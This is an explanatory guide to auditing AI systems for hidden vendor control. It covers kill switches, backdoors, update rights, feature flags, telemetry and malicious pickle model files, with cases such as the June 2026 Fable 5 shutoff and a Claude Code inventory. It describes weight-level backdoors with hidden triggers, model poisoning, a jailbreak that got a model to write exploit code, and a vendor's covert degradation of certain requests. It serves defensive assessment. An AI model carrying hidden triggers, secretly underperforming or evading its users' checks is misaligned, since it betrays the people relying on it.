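# How to check an AI system for hidden vendor control: kill switches, backdoors and update rights

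## What a buyer has to rule out, and why vendor updates make it hard

Vendor control is a supplier's power to stop, limit, steer or get into an AI system after delivery. Much of this power is ordinary and usually covered by the contract, such as fixing faults, cancelling unpaid licences and shipping new versions. It becomes a problem when the buyer does not know about it, or when a third party, such as the vendor's government, could use it. People who check for vendor control look for control features, meaning anything in a system that gives an outsider this power, whether it blocks use outright or only changes what the system will do.

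The problem is older than modern AI. Around 2010, several Western countries began to doubt whether their telephone networks should run on equipment from the Chinese makers Huawei and ZTE, and some shut the companies out. Lysne (2018), in *The Huawei and Snowden Questions*, knew of no evidence that either company had misused its position. He reviewed methods from code analysis to live testing and concluded that the state of the art did not allow a buyer to verify equipment from a maker it does not trust. AI systems have the same problem and also contain a component that nobody can read line by line.

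### Three questions, and who asks them

A buyer wants to know whether someone can switch the system off, restrict or alter it, or get into it. Suppose a hospital buys a triage model, an AI system that uses notes and vital signs to rank arriving emergency patients by urgency. The model runs on a server in the hospital's basement, and its foreign vendor ships monthly updates and keeps a login for support. The hospital wants to know whether the vendor could stop the ranking, whether a change could push certain patients down the list, and whether the support login opens a path to patient records. The answers can differ. For example, a server with no outside connection may be safe from remote shutdown, but the model on it may still rank patients wrongly because of something in its training.

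Companies worry most about the off switch, and an incident in June 2026 gave them reason to. According to TechRadar's *Why governance and visibility are the real defense against AI sovereignty risks*, an opinion piece by the head of a security firm, the US government ordered the AI developer Anthropic to cut off all users outside the country from two newly released models. Anthropic could not reliably tell who was logging in from where, so it withdrew the models for everyone, including its American customers. It restored access two and a half weeks later, though one of the models stayed restricted to a small number of approved US organisations. Anthropic needed no hidden mechanism to do this because the models ran on computers it controlled, and customers could know without any inspection that access could end.

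States that import AI consider these risks for their whole economies. Reiners (2026), in *Washington Could Defuse Europe’s “Kill Switch” Fears*, links the brief shutoff to Europe's growing interest in having its own AI. ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* cites a survey in which 74% of respondents worried about losing access to services, but the company behind the survey, Proton, sells European alternatives to American cloud products and benefits from that worry. The fear of intrusion is older. Schneier (2019), in *Supply-Chain Security and Trust*, pointed out that China could require Huawei to put backdoors into the 5G routers it sells abroad, to eavesdrop or, worse, to take control of the routers during a war.

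Defence ministries are mainly concerned with war. In 2007 Syrian radar apparently failed just as Israeli jets arrived to bomb a suspected nuclear site, and an alleged leak from a US defence contractor later suggested that a European chip maker had built a kill switch into its chips. Lysne warns that nobody has ever proved the story, but adds that buyers seldom have hard evidence to dismiss such stories either.

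### The parts of an AI system that can carry a control feature

What the hospital thinks of as "the model" is a stack of parts, often from different suppliers.

The weights, at the centre of the system, are the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model behaves. A control feature in the weights is a learned behaviour, such as refusing certain requests or giving a wrong ranking only on a trigger (the input, date, place or event that sets off hidden behaviour). On their own, weights only turn an input into an output. They cannot open a network connection or read a disk, so the triage model can leak records only if another program acts on its output.

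*Malicious AI Models Undermine Software Supply-Chain Security*, an article in the computing journal *Communications of the ACM*, describes attackers hiding ordinary malicious code in the files that hold a model's weights. Pickle, a common Python file format, allows a file to run commands when a computer loads it. A hospital that loads a malicious model in this format can lose control of its server before the model ranks any patients. The article recommends formats such as safetensors, which avoid this problem but do not protect against behaviour that the weights themselves have learned.

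The program that runs the model loads the weights, feeds in each patient's data and collects the result, using libraries that other people wrote. It is a likely place for a licence check or a speed limit. It can also fetch remote configuration, which is settings from the vendor that change the system's behaviour without a new version. The surrounding software and tools include the nurses' screen, the filters on input and output, the standing instructions sent with every request, and the connections to the records system. A vendor can change the triage by rewriting the standing instructions, without changing the weights.

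Firmware, the software built into devices such as network cards and disk drives, runs underneath the operating system. Someone who inspects the server only through the operating system can miss a control feature there. Cloud accounts are the easiest part to forget. If the triage program has to confirm its licence or its users' identities with a service elsewhere, a lapsed account can stop a machine in the hospital's own basement.

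Someone other than the vendor may interfere with the product. Lysne recalls that, according to documents from Edward Snowden, the US National Security Agency manipulated Cisco routers and servers so that they sent internet traffic back to the agency, and no evidence showed that Cisco knew. A buyer therefore has to trust everyone who can change the product during delivery or afterwards.

### Backdoor, flaw or disclosed feature

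A backdoor is a deliberately planted way to bypass a system's normal behaviour or access rules. In *Backdoors*, a 2018 conference paper, Thomas and Francillon divide a backdoor into four components: an input source, such as a network connection; a trigger, which checks the input; a payload, the steps that follow when the check succeeds; and a privileged state, the access the intruder gains. They distinguish backdoors from similar things by comparing what the developer designed, what actually runs, and what the user expects.

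| | In the developer's design | In the running system | In the user's expectations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intentional backdoor | Yes | Yes | No |
| Deniable backdoor | Nobody can tell | Yes | No |
| Accidental vulnerability | No | Yes | No |
| Standard privileged access | Yes | Yes | Yes |

An inspector can study the running system and ask the users what they expected, but judging intent requires knowing the developer's design, which an outsider cannot see.

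Sometimes the code itself shows that a backdoor was deliberate. One of the paper's examples is a D-Link router that let anyone past the login page if their browser identified itself with a particular string, which contained "joel backdoor" spelled backwards. But a planted backdoor can also look like a mistake. In a buffer overflow, a program copies more data into a stretch of memory than the space can hold, and an attacker uses the surplus to take over. Programmers often make this error by accident, and one who makes it on purpose creates a backdoor with the same code. Thomas and Francillon conclude that nobody can distinguish the two on purely technical grounds. Evidence of intent then has to come from elsewhere, such as the log of who made which change and when.

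All eleven real-world backdoors that the paper lists had explicit checks like the router's, so none was deniable. This doesn't show that deniable backdoors are rare, because a backdoor that passes for a bug gets reported and patched as one and never appears on a list of backdoors.

Examining a device's code can leave it unclear whether the device has a backdoor, as a dispute over a bedside monitor shows. In January 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) warned hospitals about the CMS8000, a patient monitor from the Chinese firm Contec. CISA's fact sheet, *Contec CMS8000 Contains a Backdoor*, reported a backdoor in all three firmware versions that its analysts examined. According to CISA's fuller advisory, *Contec Health CMS8000 Patient Monitor (Update A)*, when someone starts an update from the device's menu, the monitor turns on its network connection if it was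 off, bypasses the existing network settings and tries to reach a fixed internet address. Whoever controls that address could overwrite files on the device.

The security firm Claroty bought a monitor, removed its memory chip and found the same routine. Claroty's *Do the CONTEC CMS8000 Patient Monitors Contain a Chinese Backdoor?* nevertheless judged it most likely an insecure design, mainly because Contec's manual prints the address and tells hospitals to assign it to their own central server. Claroty's reading seems more plausible, since a spy would be unlikely to publish the address, though publishing it could also serve as cover. The two sides still gave hospitals much the same advice, which was to block the address and get rid of the device.

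Disclosure separates features that the buyer has accepted from backdoors and flaws. Zdziarski (2016), in *Backdoor*, proposes three tests: intent, consent and access. A mechanism must meet all three to count as a backdoor, so a support login that the hospital knew about and agreed to is not one, however much power it gives. Some legislators want AI systems to have a shutdown feature. ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* reports on the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill from July 2026 that would force US developers to throttle, suspend or shut down AI systems that threaten catastrophic damage. Under such a law, a foreign buyer would know that the switch exists and would have to ask who may use it.

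The boundary between legitimate control and sabotage is even less clear with models. Developers train models to refuse some requests and usually describe this as safety work. A buyer who legitimately needs those requests answered, and wasn't told about the refusals, experiences the same training as sabotage. Semgrep, a security company, wrote in its blog post *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (2026) that "one user's model poisoning is another's alignment problem."

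### Updates as a standing means of control

According to Lysne, buying an electronic device, unlike buying a hammer, begins a long relationship with its makers. This is because the buyer cannot see most of what the device does, the maker can keep changing it through software updates, and an internet connection lets the maker receive data from it or even operate it remotely.

Updates are the hardest of these to give up. Attackers find errors in software, and a hospital that refuses updates leaves known holes open to criminals, so the buyer installs what the vendor sends. But the same mechanism can also overwrite working files with any code. According to Claroty, the Contec monitor's update routine checked that a file with the expected name existed at the fixed address, then copied everything there over the monitor's own programs. In 2022, Claroty researchers impersonated that address, loaded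 their own code onto a monitor and gained full control, including the ability to fake a patient's vital signs.

A better design would require a digital signature on each update, so that the device rejects files from impostors. But a signature only proves who sent an update, not what the update does. The hospital would still be exposed to the vendor, who holds the signing key, and to a government that can compel the vendor to use it.

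Vendor update rights, the contractual or technical power to change a system after the buyer has accepted it, matter even when everyone is honest on the day of the sale. Lysne argues that trust in a vendor has to cover the whole life of the product. The company may change owners, or its government may change its demands, and the next update carries the effects to every machine the company has sold. The company's own programmers may not know about a backdoor, since someone can insert it through the tools that turn their source code into a working program.

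An update can also invalidate earlier tests of an AI system. If the hospital spends the spring checking the triage model on thousands of old cases, the results apply to the weights the model had then. The June update may bring new weights, which can change the ranking even if the code stays the same. If the hospital freezes the model to keep those results valid, it gives up repairs and improvements, and the vendor can put pressure on the hospital by withholding them.

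### Why absence is harder to show than presence

If the hospital's engineers see the triage program shut down even once on a command from outside, they know someone can switch it off, whatever they later conclude about intent. If they find nothing, a control feature could still exist in a place they didn't look, respond to an input they didn't try, or arrive in a later version.

Hidden behaviour can wait for conditions that no tester thinks of, and it can also change when it detects a test. Volkswagen fitted diesel engines with electronics that cut emissions when they detected monitoring, but in ordinary use the cars emitted nitrogen oxides at up to 40 times the US limit. Lysne points out that the authorities caught the fraud by studying the engine's behaviour, not by analysing the chip. A kill switch offers less to measure because it has no visible effect until someone uses it.

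The usual computer security tools do not solve this problem. Virus scanners look for the fingerprints of known malicious code or compare a system with a copy known to be clean. A buyer who suspects the vendor cannot rely on that comparison, because the vendor supplies the supposedly clean copy.

There is also a mathematical limit, which Lysne traces through Alan Turing to Fred Cohen's doctoral thesis on computer viruses in 1985. Let *B* be some unwanted behaviour, and suppose that someone has written a checker *P* that examines any program and always answers correctly whether the program will do *B*. Then a programmer can write a program *Q* that works as follows:

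*Q*: run *P* on *Q*; if *P* answers "yes", stop; if *P* answers "no", do *B*.

If the checker *P* answers "yes", *Q* stops without doing *B*. If it answers "no", *Q* does *B*. *P* is wrong either way, so no such checker can exist. The argument works for any *B*, including behaviour that waits for an outside trigger.

This proof rules out only a checker that is right about every possible program, and a buyer can accept a less accurate one. Lysne suggests accepting many false alarms in exchange for few misses, and asking vendors to build systems that pass. The realistic aim is then to make it hard for a vendor to hide something on purpose, with a high risk of getting caught. Aviation and finance work the same way, since nobody there can guarantee that security will never fail.

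How fully a buyer can rule out hidden control depends on the component, and weights are harder to analyse than ordinary programs. Semgrep says engineers can take a program apart and describe its behaviour completely, but that nothing close to this is possible for weights. The claim about programs is too strong for large ones, since Lysne found that the tools for this work had succeeded on limited problems but came nowhere near handling whole systems. Semgrep also reports that there is no public evidence of anyone deliberately poisoning a widely used open model, one whose weights anyone can download and run. But it says no reliable method exists for detecting such tampering, so the lack of evidence offers little reassurance.

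The asymmetry also hurts honest vendors, because they cannot prove that their products contain no backdoors. Huawei offered customers its source code for inspection. Lysne welcomed the offer but explained that inspection could not provide that proof, because machines run a translation of the source code, and whoever controls the translation can add a backdoor that the source code never contained.

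## Sort the control features: hard and soft, disclosed and undisclosed

A buyer should sort the possible control features before looking for them, because a test that detects a remote shutdown command can miss a model that gives some customers worse answers.

Hard and soft control features differ in their effect. A hard feature blocks use outright, such as when the vendor of the hospital's triage model revokes the hospital's login or lets its licence expire. A soft feature changes what the system will do or how well it works, such as when the vendor rewrites the standing instructions and the model starts to rank chest pain lower.

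Terms such as "kill switch" and "hard stop" have no standard definition. RiskTemplate's *AI Kill Switch* (2026), a guide for companies that run their own models, uses "hard stop" for a switch that halts a model entirely, and treats it as one of several layers of control. An article on the legal site Mondaq counts any technical means of preventing access as a kill switch, including disconnecting a user from a data centre. The proposed AI Kill Switch Act also covers slowing a system down, according to TechTarget. A vendor that denies having a kill switch may be denying only one of these things, so a buyer gets a clearer answer by asking about each separately.

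GPS once had a soft, publicly known control feature. The US government deliberately degraded the civilian signal, so receivers kept working but gave less accurate positions. It ended the practice in 2000, and in 2007 it committed to building future satellites without the capability. Chavez (2026), in the Lawfare essay *The Kill Switch and the Long Arm*, cites this as a limited precedent for restraint. The 2007 commitment gave users stronger assurance, because a government can easily resume a practice it has stopped but cannot easily add a missing capability to satellites in orbit.

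### Features that fall between hard and soft

A rate limit is the maximum number of requests that a customer can make in a given time. Suppose ten patients an hour reach the emergency department and the vendor cuts the hospital's limit to one request an hour. The triage program still answers, and the vendor can truthfully say that nobody switched it off, but nine patients in ten get no ranking. Gartner, a technology advisory firm, warns that heavy rate limits or the removal of a single tool can stop a customer's business process. An inspector who finds a rate limit still has to ask how low the vendor can set it.

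A withheld update works more slowly than a kill switch. Lockheed Martin's *There Is No Kill Switch Pentagon Denies F35 Rumours* reports that the Pentagon denied rumours of a switch that could remotely disable the F-35 fighter jets the US had sold abroad. But TWZ's *You Don’t Need A Kill Switch To Hobble Exported F-35s* says the US would not need one, because foreign fleets would soon become unusable without American maintenance, logistics and computer networks.

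Software can fail its owner in the same way, since a hospital that gets no security updates may eventually have to disconnect the triage server itself. Chavez notes that when the US government banned products from the Russian antivirus maker Kaspersky, it let American users keep receiving updates for a time, which suggests it recognised the problem. A code review would not reveal this kind of control, because the program contains no switch and the vendor's power comes from the buyer's need for the next update.

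A vendor can also use a remote setting to turn off one function. Unleash, which sells software for this, gives the example of an AI agent that starts issuing unintended refunds. The operator changes a setting to stop the refunds. If the triage vendor turned off the ranking of children this way, a general hospital would lose part of the system and a children's hospital would lose all of it.

It is therefore best to sort features one job at a time. A feature is hard for a job if it lets the vendor stop the buyer from doing that job, even gradually.

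### Cutting off a system and reaching its data

The division into hard and soft does not cover a vendor who only reads data. Someone who copies patient records through a support login neither stops the triage model nor changes its rankings. A buyer therefore also has to ask whether each feature denies use or gives access to data, and whether the vendor disclosed it.

Chavez argues that European politicians confuse two American powers, which he calls the kill switch and the long arm. The kill switch disables or degrades a system by cutting off the access or updates it needs. Under sanctions law, the US Treasury can forbid American firms from dealing with a named person or organisation. Under export control law, the Commerce Department can block US technology based on its destination, use or type of customer.

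Under the CLOUD Act, US authorities can make an American provider hand over data it holds abroad. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act let them compel providers to secretly help spy on foreigners overseas. That section lapsed in June 2026, though collection under existing approvals continues into 2027.

The two powers call for different defences. If a hospital encrypts its stored records and keeps the key, a provider under a court order can hand over only scrambled files. But encryption does not keep a service running, and it protects less once the service has to read the records to rank patients. Microsoft has promised to keep a copy of its code in Switzerland that European partners could use if someone forced the company to stop service. This could soften a cutoff, but it would not protect any data.

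Chavez thinks European ownership solves only part of the problem, because a European service may still depend on American chips, models or updates. He concludes that only Washington can remove the risk, by limiting when it will use either power and eventually writing those limits into law.

The European Commission has proposed a different answer, the Cloud and AI Development Act, which would sort services into four levels of assurance. The top level would require full control of the supply chain, so Chavez's point about American inputs would not apply to a service that met it. His remaining objection is that Europe could spend years and billions of euros for an uncertain return, so the disagreement is largely about cost and feasibility.

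His two categories, cutting off the customer and taking its data, leave out the risk that an outsider changes an AI system's output. For example, someone could change how the hospital's triage model ranks patients without doing either. A buyer should therefore check for all three effects.

| Feature in the hospital's system | Can it stop use? | Can it change the rankings? | Can it reach patient data? |
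|---|---|---|---|
| Licence check | Yes | No | Only what the check sends |
| Standing instructions | Yes, by making the model refuse | Yes | Not without other software |
| Support login with administrator rights | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Monthly update | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the server can send data out |

### The June 2026 order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the two models in the June shutoff, on 9 June 2026. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 has fewer and is for a small group of partners working on cyber defence.

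On the evening of 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. According to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a copy of a Bloomberg report, Lutnick required a licence before Anthropic gave either model to any "foreign person" anywhere. He threatened criminal and civil penalties and did not explain why the restriction was necessary. The order applied to foreign nationals inside the US as well as people abroad, so it covered Anthropic's foreign employees and people such as a French engineer working in Boston on a temporary visa.

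American users lost access too because the order took effect immediately and, as *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains, the company could not reliably check nationality in real time. Anthropic's other models kept running.

On 26 June Lutnick let a select group use Mythos 5 again. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) puts the group at over 100 US companies and federal agencies. *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* (Washington Examiner) reports that he kept the right to change the licence requirements later. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day.

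The two sides disagree about the cause. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) gives the government's account, from White House adviser David Sacks. He said a trusted partner had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model. Sacks claimed that Amodei refused. IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* reports that a senior official told Politico export controls were "a last resort".

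Anthropic answered that the jailbreak was minor. Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that demonstrated an exploit. Anthropic reported that several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reported a different concern, that China might have gained access to Mythos.

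The public evidence does not settle the dispute. Anthropic ran the comparison itself and had an interest in the result, while Lutnick's letter contained no technical argument. The government lifted the controls after Anthropic trained a new filter against the reported technique, which fits the jailbreak explanation but does not show how dangerous the jailbreak was.

The legal basis is also uncertain. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that a person who prompts a hosted model receives only an answer, never the weights or source code, so calling this an export is a stretch. The essay also calls Lutnick's reliance on a rule about military intelligence users odd, because the rule covers a defined set of countries, including Russia and China, and he applied it to all foreigners.

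Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, finds the legal authority plausible but doubts that it clearly covers remote use. He notes that in January the House of Representatives thought it necessary to pass a bill extending export controls to remote access. Anthropic complied within hours and objected afterwards, so the service stopped despite these doubts.

The shutoff was therefore a hard, disclosed control feature that denied use. Mondaq quotes a clause from Anthropic's standard terms that lets the company suspend access when the law prohibits the service, without liability for the customer's losses. Customers could not learn from the clause when or why the government would step in.

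The order did not cover customers' data, but Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) mentions that the company separately requires 30-day retention of customer data with Fable 5 so that it can investigate jailbreaks. A US authority could demand that data while Anthropic holds it.

Mondaq explains that when a model runs on the buyer's own machines, a remote shutdown needs some form of access to those machines, and the buyer may be able to block the command. Renting a data centre in the buyer's own country does not give the same protection if the vendor can still connect to it and shut the service down.

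The cutoff also led to a soft restriction. Anthropic's new filter sends blocked requests to an older model, Opus 4.8, and tells the user. The company admits that the filter flags harmless requests more often during routine coding. According to *Fable's return and fallout*, some users reported worse performance and more restricted coding days after Fable 5 returned. A customer's test results from 10 June might therefore no longer have been valid on 1 July.

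### The prosecutor's email at the International Criminal Court

In February 2025 President Trump issued a decree that led to sanctions on Karim Khan, chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court (ICC), which had issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister. Khan then lost his Microsoft email account. The Associated Press reported in May that Microsoft had blocked it.

Techzine's *Microsoft denies having suspended any services to ICC* reports that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, denied that the company had stopped or suspended services to the court. Microsoft added in its own statement that it had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to the official's disconnection. Both statements are about the court as a customer, so they could be true even if Microsoft had insisted that the official lose his account.

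A Microsoft executive, Hugh Milward, later told a UK parliamentary committee that the ICC, "not Microsoft", had decided to turn off the email. The company then asked Parliament to correct the record, according to Briefly's *Microsoft asks UK Parliament to correct US sanction evidence*. Chavez says the correction followed reports that Microsoft had warned the court to cut Khan off or lose service entirely.

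If that is right, the court may have disconnected the account under pressure from its vendor, which was responding to the US government. A log of administrators' actions could show who disabled the account but might not show what the vendor had threatened. For that, an investigator would need the correspondence between the vendor and the court.

The feature was ordinary, since an administrator of a hosted email service can normally disable accounts. Who made the decision remains in dispute. The UK government had little independent evidence. Parallel Parliament's *Microsoft* (2025) records that when a member of parliament asked about the implications for the government's own use of Microsoft products, the government cited the company's denial and declined to comment further.

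By September 2026 the court was dealing with the need to reduce its reliance on US technology, which Anderson's interview *US sanctions* (2026) covers. In *Microsoft ends cooperation with ICC*, Aliyeva relays a claim that Microsoft has stopped working with the court altogether, but the claim comes from one defence lawyer quoted by the Russian news agency TASS. Sanctions on the whole court would put far more than one mailbox at risk, and Aliyeva also cites a Wall Street Journal report that Washington was preparing them, with a transition period of six to seven months.

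### Disclosed limits that users cannot see

Fable 5 also launched with a soft control feature that was disclosed in its system card but hidden during use. Willison (2026), a software developer, quotes a passage from the 319-page card, a document about the model's abilities and risks that Anthropic published with the release. Anthropic wrote that it would limit Fable 5's effectiveness on requests about building advanced language models and that users would not see the limit at work.

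Anthropic listed three possible methods:

- **Prompt modification** changes the text that the model receives.
- **Steering vectors** are numbers added to the model's internal calculations to push its answers in a chosen direction.
- **Parameter-efficient fine-tuning** is a small amount of extra training that adjusts only a limited set of numbers.

The company estimated that the limit would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. A reader of the system card would know the feature existed, but a user who got a poor answer could not tell whether the limit had caused it.

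After protests from researchers, Anthropic said it would make the limit visible, as Willison (2026) reported on 11 June. The company explained that visible safeguards take longer to build because users can probe them for weaknesses, while invisible ones can target fewer requests and be released sooner. It apologised for making the wrong trade-off. An honest vendor could hide a limit for the same reasons, so secrecy alone does not prove bad intent.

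The episode shows why a buyer needs different methods for hard and soft features. Hard features usually depend on a mechanism that an inspector can look for, such as a check on a login, an expiry date or a command from the vendor's server. The inspector can also disconnect the system to see whether it keeps working.

A soft feature may leave nothing to find except a change in behaviour, so the buyer has to measure that change. If 0.03% of requests are affected, the buyer would need about 10,000 randomly chosen requests for a 95% chance of including even one affected request. They would then have to notice that a plausible answer was worse than it should have been. A random sample would also mislead most customers, because the affected requests came from a small number of organisations. A hospital might never encounter the limit, while a company building language models could encounter it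 every day.

A measured change in behaviour does not prove sabotage, because the vendor may have intended it, published it and had a lawful reason for it. Limits trained into Claude, Anthropic's family of models, have already come before American courts. A buyer should compare the measured behaviour with the contract, the system card and the release notes. The buyer can then decide whether to accept any restriction disclosed there, and should ask the vendor to explain any undisclosed one before relying on the system.

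## List every route by which the vendor can reach the system

A vendor needs a way into the system to use any control feature. To stop a hospital's triage model, for example, it would need an open connection, a working login or something it had already put on the server. A buyer should list these routes before testing so that the tests cover all of them.

Each route needs a document that discloses it and an observation that confirms it, because the two may not match. The hospital's contract may mention a support login that its engineers can't find. Its firewall, which controls traffic in and out of the network, may record a connection that no contract mentions. The undisclosed connection is more worrying, because no agreement limits how the vendor uses it.

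| Route | What it lets the vendor do | What reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted access and accounts | Suspend the buyer, swap the model, read requests | Terms of service; a trial with a disabled test account |
| Licence check | Stop the program when the licence lapses | Licence agreement; a start with the network cable unplugged |
| Update server | Replace any part of the program | Release notes; file fingerprints from before and after an update |
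| Remote configuration | Switch functions, limits or models without a new version | Settings manual; settings files on the buyer's disk |
| Telemetry (usage data that a program sends to its maker) | Learn who uses the system and how | Privacy documents; outgoing traffic while nobody is working |
| Support login | Do anything the account's rights allow | Maintenance contract; the server's list of accounts and logins |
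| Expiring certificate | Stop the system by declining to renew it | The expiry date in the certificate; a test with the clock set forward |
| Outside tools that the system calls | Change or withdraw a service the system needs, and see what the system sends to it | The list of tools and their permissions; logs of calls |
| Code that loads with a model file | Run commands on the buyer's machine | The file format; a first load on an isolated machine |

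Certificates are easy to overlook. A certificate is a digital document that proves a computer's identity until an expiry date. A program that accepts only valid certificates stops working on that date unless someone issues a new one. The vendor sends no command, so the network log shows nothing unusual beforehand.

The buyer needs to know what the triage program does when its licence check gets no answer. If the program keeps running, engineers say it fails open, and the vendor cannot stop it just by closing the licence server. If it refuses to start, it fails closed, and a broken network cable will stop it as a cancelled licence would.

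Telemetry can also be a way in. When a program opens a connection to send usage data, the server's reply can contain new settings, and a firewall that blocks only incoming connections will not stop it. Some makers help buyers check what leaves the machine. For example, the AI assistant OpenClaw has a command that prints exactly what its next telemetry request would send.

### A worked inventory of Claude Code

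Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, runs on a developer's computer, where it can edit files and run commands. It normally sends its requests to a model that Anthropic hosts. Outsiders know an unusual amount about the program because of a mistake on 31 March 2026. According to The Hacker News (2026), version 2.1.88 included a source map, a file that lets people recover a program's original code, which exposed nearly 2,000 files with more than 512,000 lines. Anthropic blamed human error in packaging and said the release exposed no customer data or credentials.

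**Hosted access.** The program sends every prompt to the model over the network, as Anthropic's *Data usage* explains. Whoever runs the model can therefore stop the assistant by closing the customer's account.

**Feature flags.** A feature flag is a named switch in a program's code, and Claude Code uses two kinds. Developers set build-time flags before release, and code they switch off never reaches the customer. A server sets runtime flags while customers use the program, so they are a form of remote configuration. *How Anthropic Hides Features in Plain Sight*, an analysis of the exposed code, counts 89 build-time flags and more than 500 runtime flags.

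Companies also use flags to release features gradually, so 500 flags are not necessarily 500 kill switches. In Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026), an Anthropic spokesperson said that dozens of flags covered features that appeared finished but had not shipped. *Transparency & Trust*, another outside analysis, warns that remote flags can silently change how the assistant behaves, but accepts that most of the mechanisms it describes have legitimate reasons.

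Both views can be right, because a company needs the same channel to withdraw a faulty feature as to make a secret change. The exposed code also doesn't show what a particular customer receives. It contains the switches, but Anthropic's servers set their values at runtime and can change them the next day.

**Managed settings.** Claude Code has a second, better documented form of remote configuration. Anthropic's *Server-managed settings* describes how a customer's administrators enter rules in a web console. Each developer's copy of Claude Code fetches the rules from Anthropic at startup and checks for changes every hour. The rules can forbid commands, choose the model or run scripts on the developer's computer.

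In an interactive session, the program asks the developer to approve risky settings, such as those that run scripts, and exits if the developer refuses. A change of model needs no approval. Automated jobs can't show the approval prompt, so risky settings apply for that run without approval.

These settings can also stop the program from starting. By default it fails open, so if it can't fetch them, it uses its last saved copy, or continues without these rules if it has none. Administrators can make it fail closed. Anthropic can also require business customers to have their settings before a session starts. In that case, a developer can't start a session if their login has expired, or if they have no saved copy and can't connect to Anthropic.

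Anthropic presents the settings as a tool for the customer's own administrators, but its servers store and deliver them, so the customer depends on Anthropic to pass them on unchanged. The customer can check this by comparing the copy saved on a developer's machine with the settings in the console. The check is incomplete because automated jobs do not save settings that would have needed approval.

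**Updates.** A new version can change how the program handles flags and settings. Administrators can also set a minimum version. According to Anthropic's *Managed settings*, an older program will then refuse to start, though sessions already running continue. A customer that freezes the program at a tested version should check this setting first.

**Telemetry and reports.** By default, the program sends usage measurements to Anthropic and error reports to Sentry, an outside error-tracking service. Anthropic says the measurements cover speed, reliability and usage patterns, and don't include code or file paths. Scientific American reported that the exposed code appears to search prompts for insults and phrases such as "this sucks" and log that the user was negative. This is compatible with Anthropic's description, since the log entry needn't contain any code, but few customers would expect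 "usage patterns" to include it.

A developer who uses the feedback command sends Anthropic the full conversation, including code, and the company keeps it for five years. Administrators can disable the command.

**Support logins and certificates.** Neither Anthropic's list of data flows nor its settings manual describes a support login to the developer's computer. When Claude Code runs in the cloud, it works on a copy of the customer's code on machines that Anthropic manages. The developer's own login is the nearest thing to an expiring certificate, since new sessions can be blocked when it expires.

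**Outside tools.** *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (Soldani, 2026) treats add-ons and connections to outside tools as part of the software supply chain. As soon as a developer enables a plugin, it can install programs, start background processes and replace the assistant's standing instructions. Whoever wrote the plugin may therefore have as much control as Anthropic. Administrators can set Claude Code to record plugin loads and tool connections in the customer's own logs.

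Before the assistant opens a web page, it sends the site's name to Anthropic, which compares it with a list of blocked sites. If the customer's firewall blocks Anthropic, the web tool stops working until someone turns the check off. This gives Anthropic direct control over one tool, and Anthropic states that the check runs even when another company hosts the model.

**Model files.** Claude Code does not load Claude's weights on the customer's computer, so there is no risk of code hidden in a model file.

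A customer can close several of these routes. One setting turns off all traffic that Anthropic considers non-essential, and Soldani notes that turning off telemetry also stops the program from evaluating feature flags. Cline, another coding assistant, still contacts its servers to check feature flags when telemetry is off.

Anthropic's *Monitoring* explains how to recognise the company's telemetry in the program's debug log. But the vendor's program writes that log, so a buyer who doubts the vendor has to measure the network traffic independently.

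The inventory also needs a date and a version number. Soldani checked the handbook against version 2.1.241 in August 2026 and again against 2.1.322 in November. In that time, Anthropic added 41 pages to its documentation and removed 29, leaving 203.

### Running a downloaded model

Suppose the hospital replaces its hosted triage model with an open-weight model that it runs on its own computers. The developer can no longer suspend an account, change the weights or read requests. Silicon Sands News (2026), an investor newsletter, cites the think tank CSIS's view that a locally hosted model does not automatically contact its maker. Any connection would have to come from the program that runs the model.

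The developer also can't recall a file that others have copied, though it can stop publishing new ones. Silicon Sands News cites a Reuters report that Chinese authorities were considering limits on foreign access to the country's most advanced models, including unreleased ones. A hospital that already had a copy of a Chinese model could keep using it but might never get the next version.

Downloading a model doesn't remove anything the developer trained into its weights. A model that refuses certain requests in the developer's data centre will also refuse them on a local server. A hidden trigger keeps working too, since it needs no message from the developer. Weights contain no clock, so a trigger tied to a date would work only if the date appeared in the input, but patient notes usually include one.

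The connection can also come back by accident. Some programs fetch the "latest" version of a model from an online library each time they start, so the publisher can change the hospital's model by uploading a new file. The University of Oxford's checklist for its staff, *Use Open-Source AI models safely*, tells them to record the exact version and never to use "latest" in a working system.

The same weights can produce different behaviour. Engineers often store a model's numbers less precisely to fit it onto cheaper hardware, and this step, called quantisation, can change its answers. So can a different version of the program that runs the model. A hospital that freezes the weights therefore also has to freeze the software around them.

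### How a model file can run code

Pickle files are dangerous because their instructions for rebuilding a saved object can name a function and the values to pass to it. Python calls that function while it loads the file.

An attacker can choose a function that runs commands on the computer. The sample code in *Malicious AI Models Undermine Software Supply-Chain Security* would not work, because it saves a deletion command as plain text, and loading the file would only return that text. The article is still right about the risk, and it adds that a hidden program could tamper with the update mechanism to bring in more malicious code or block repairs.

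Attackers have used this method. Silicon Sands News reports that David Cohen of the security firm JFrog found more than 100 malicious models on Hugging Face, a large online model library, in early 2024. The main example connected the victim's machine to an outside address and gave the attacker a command line on that machine.

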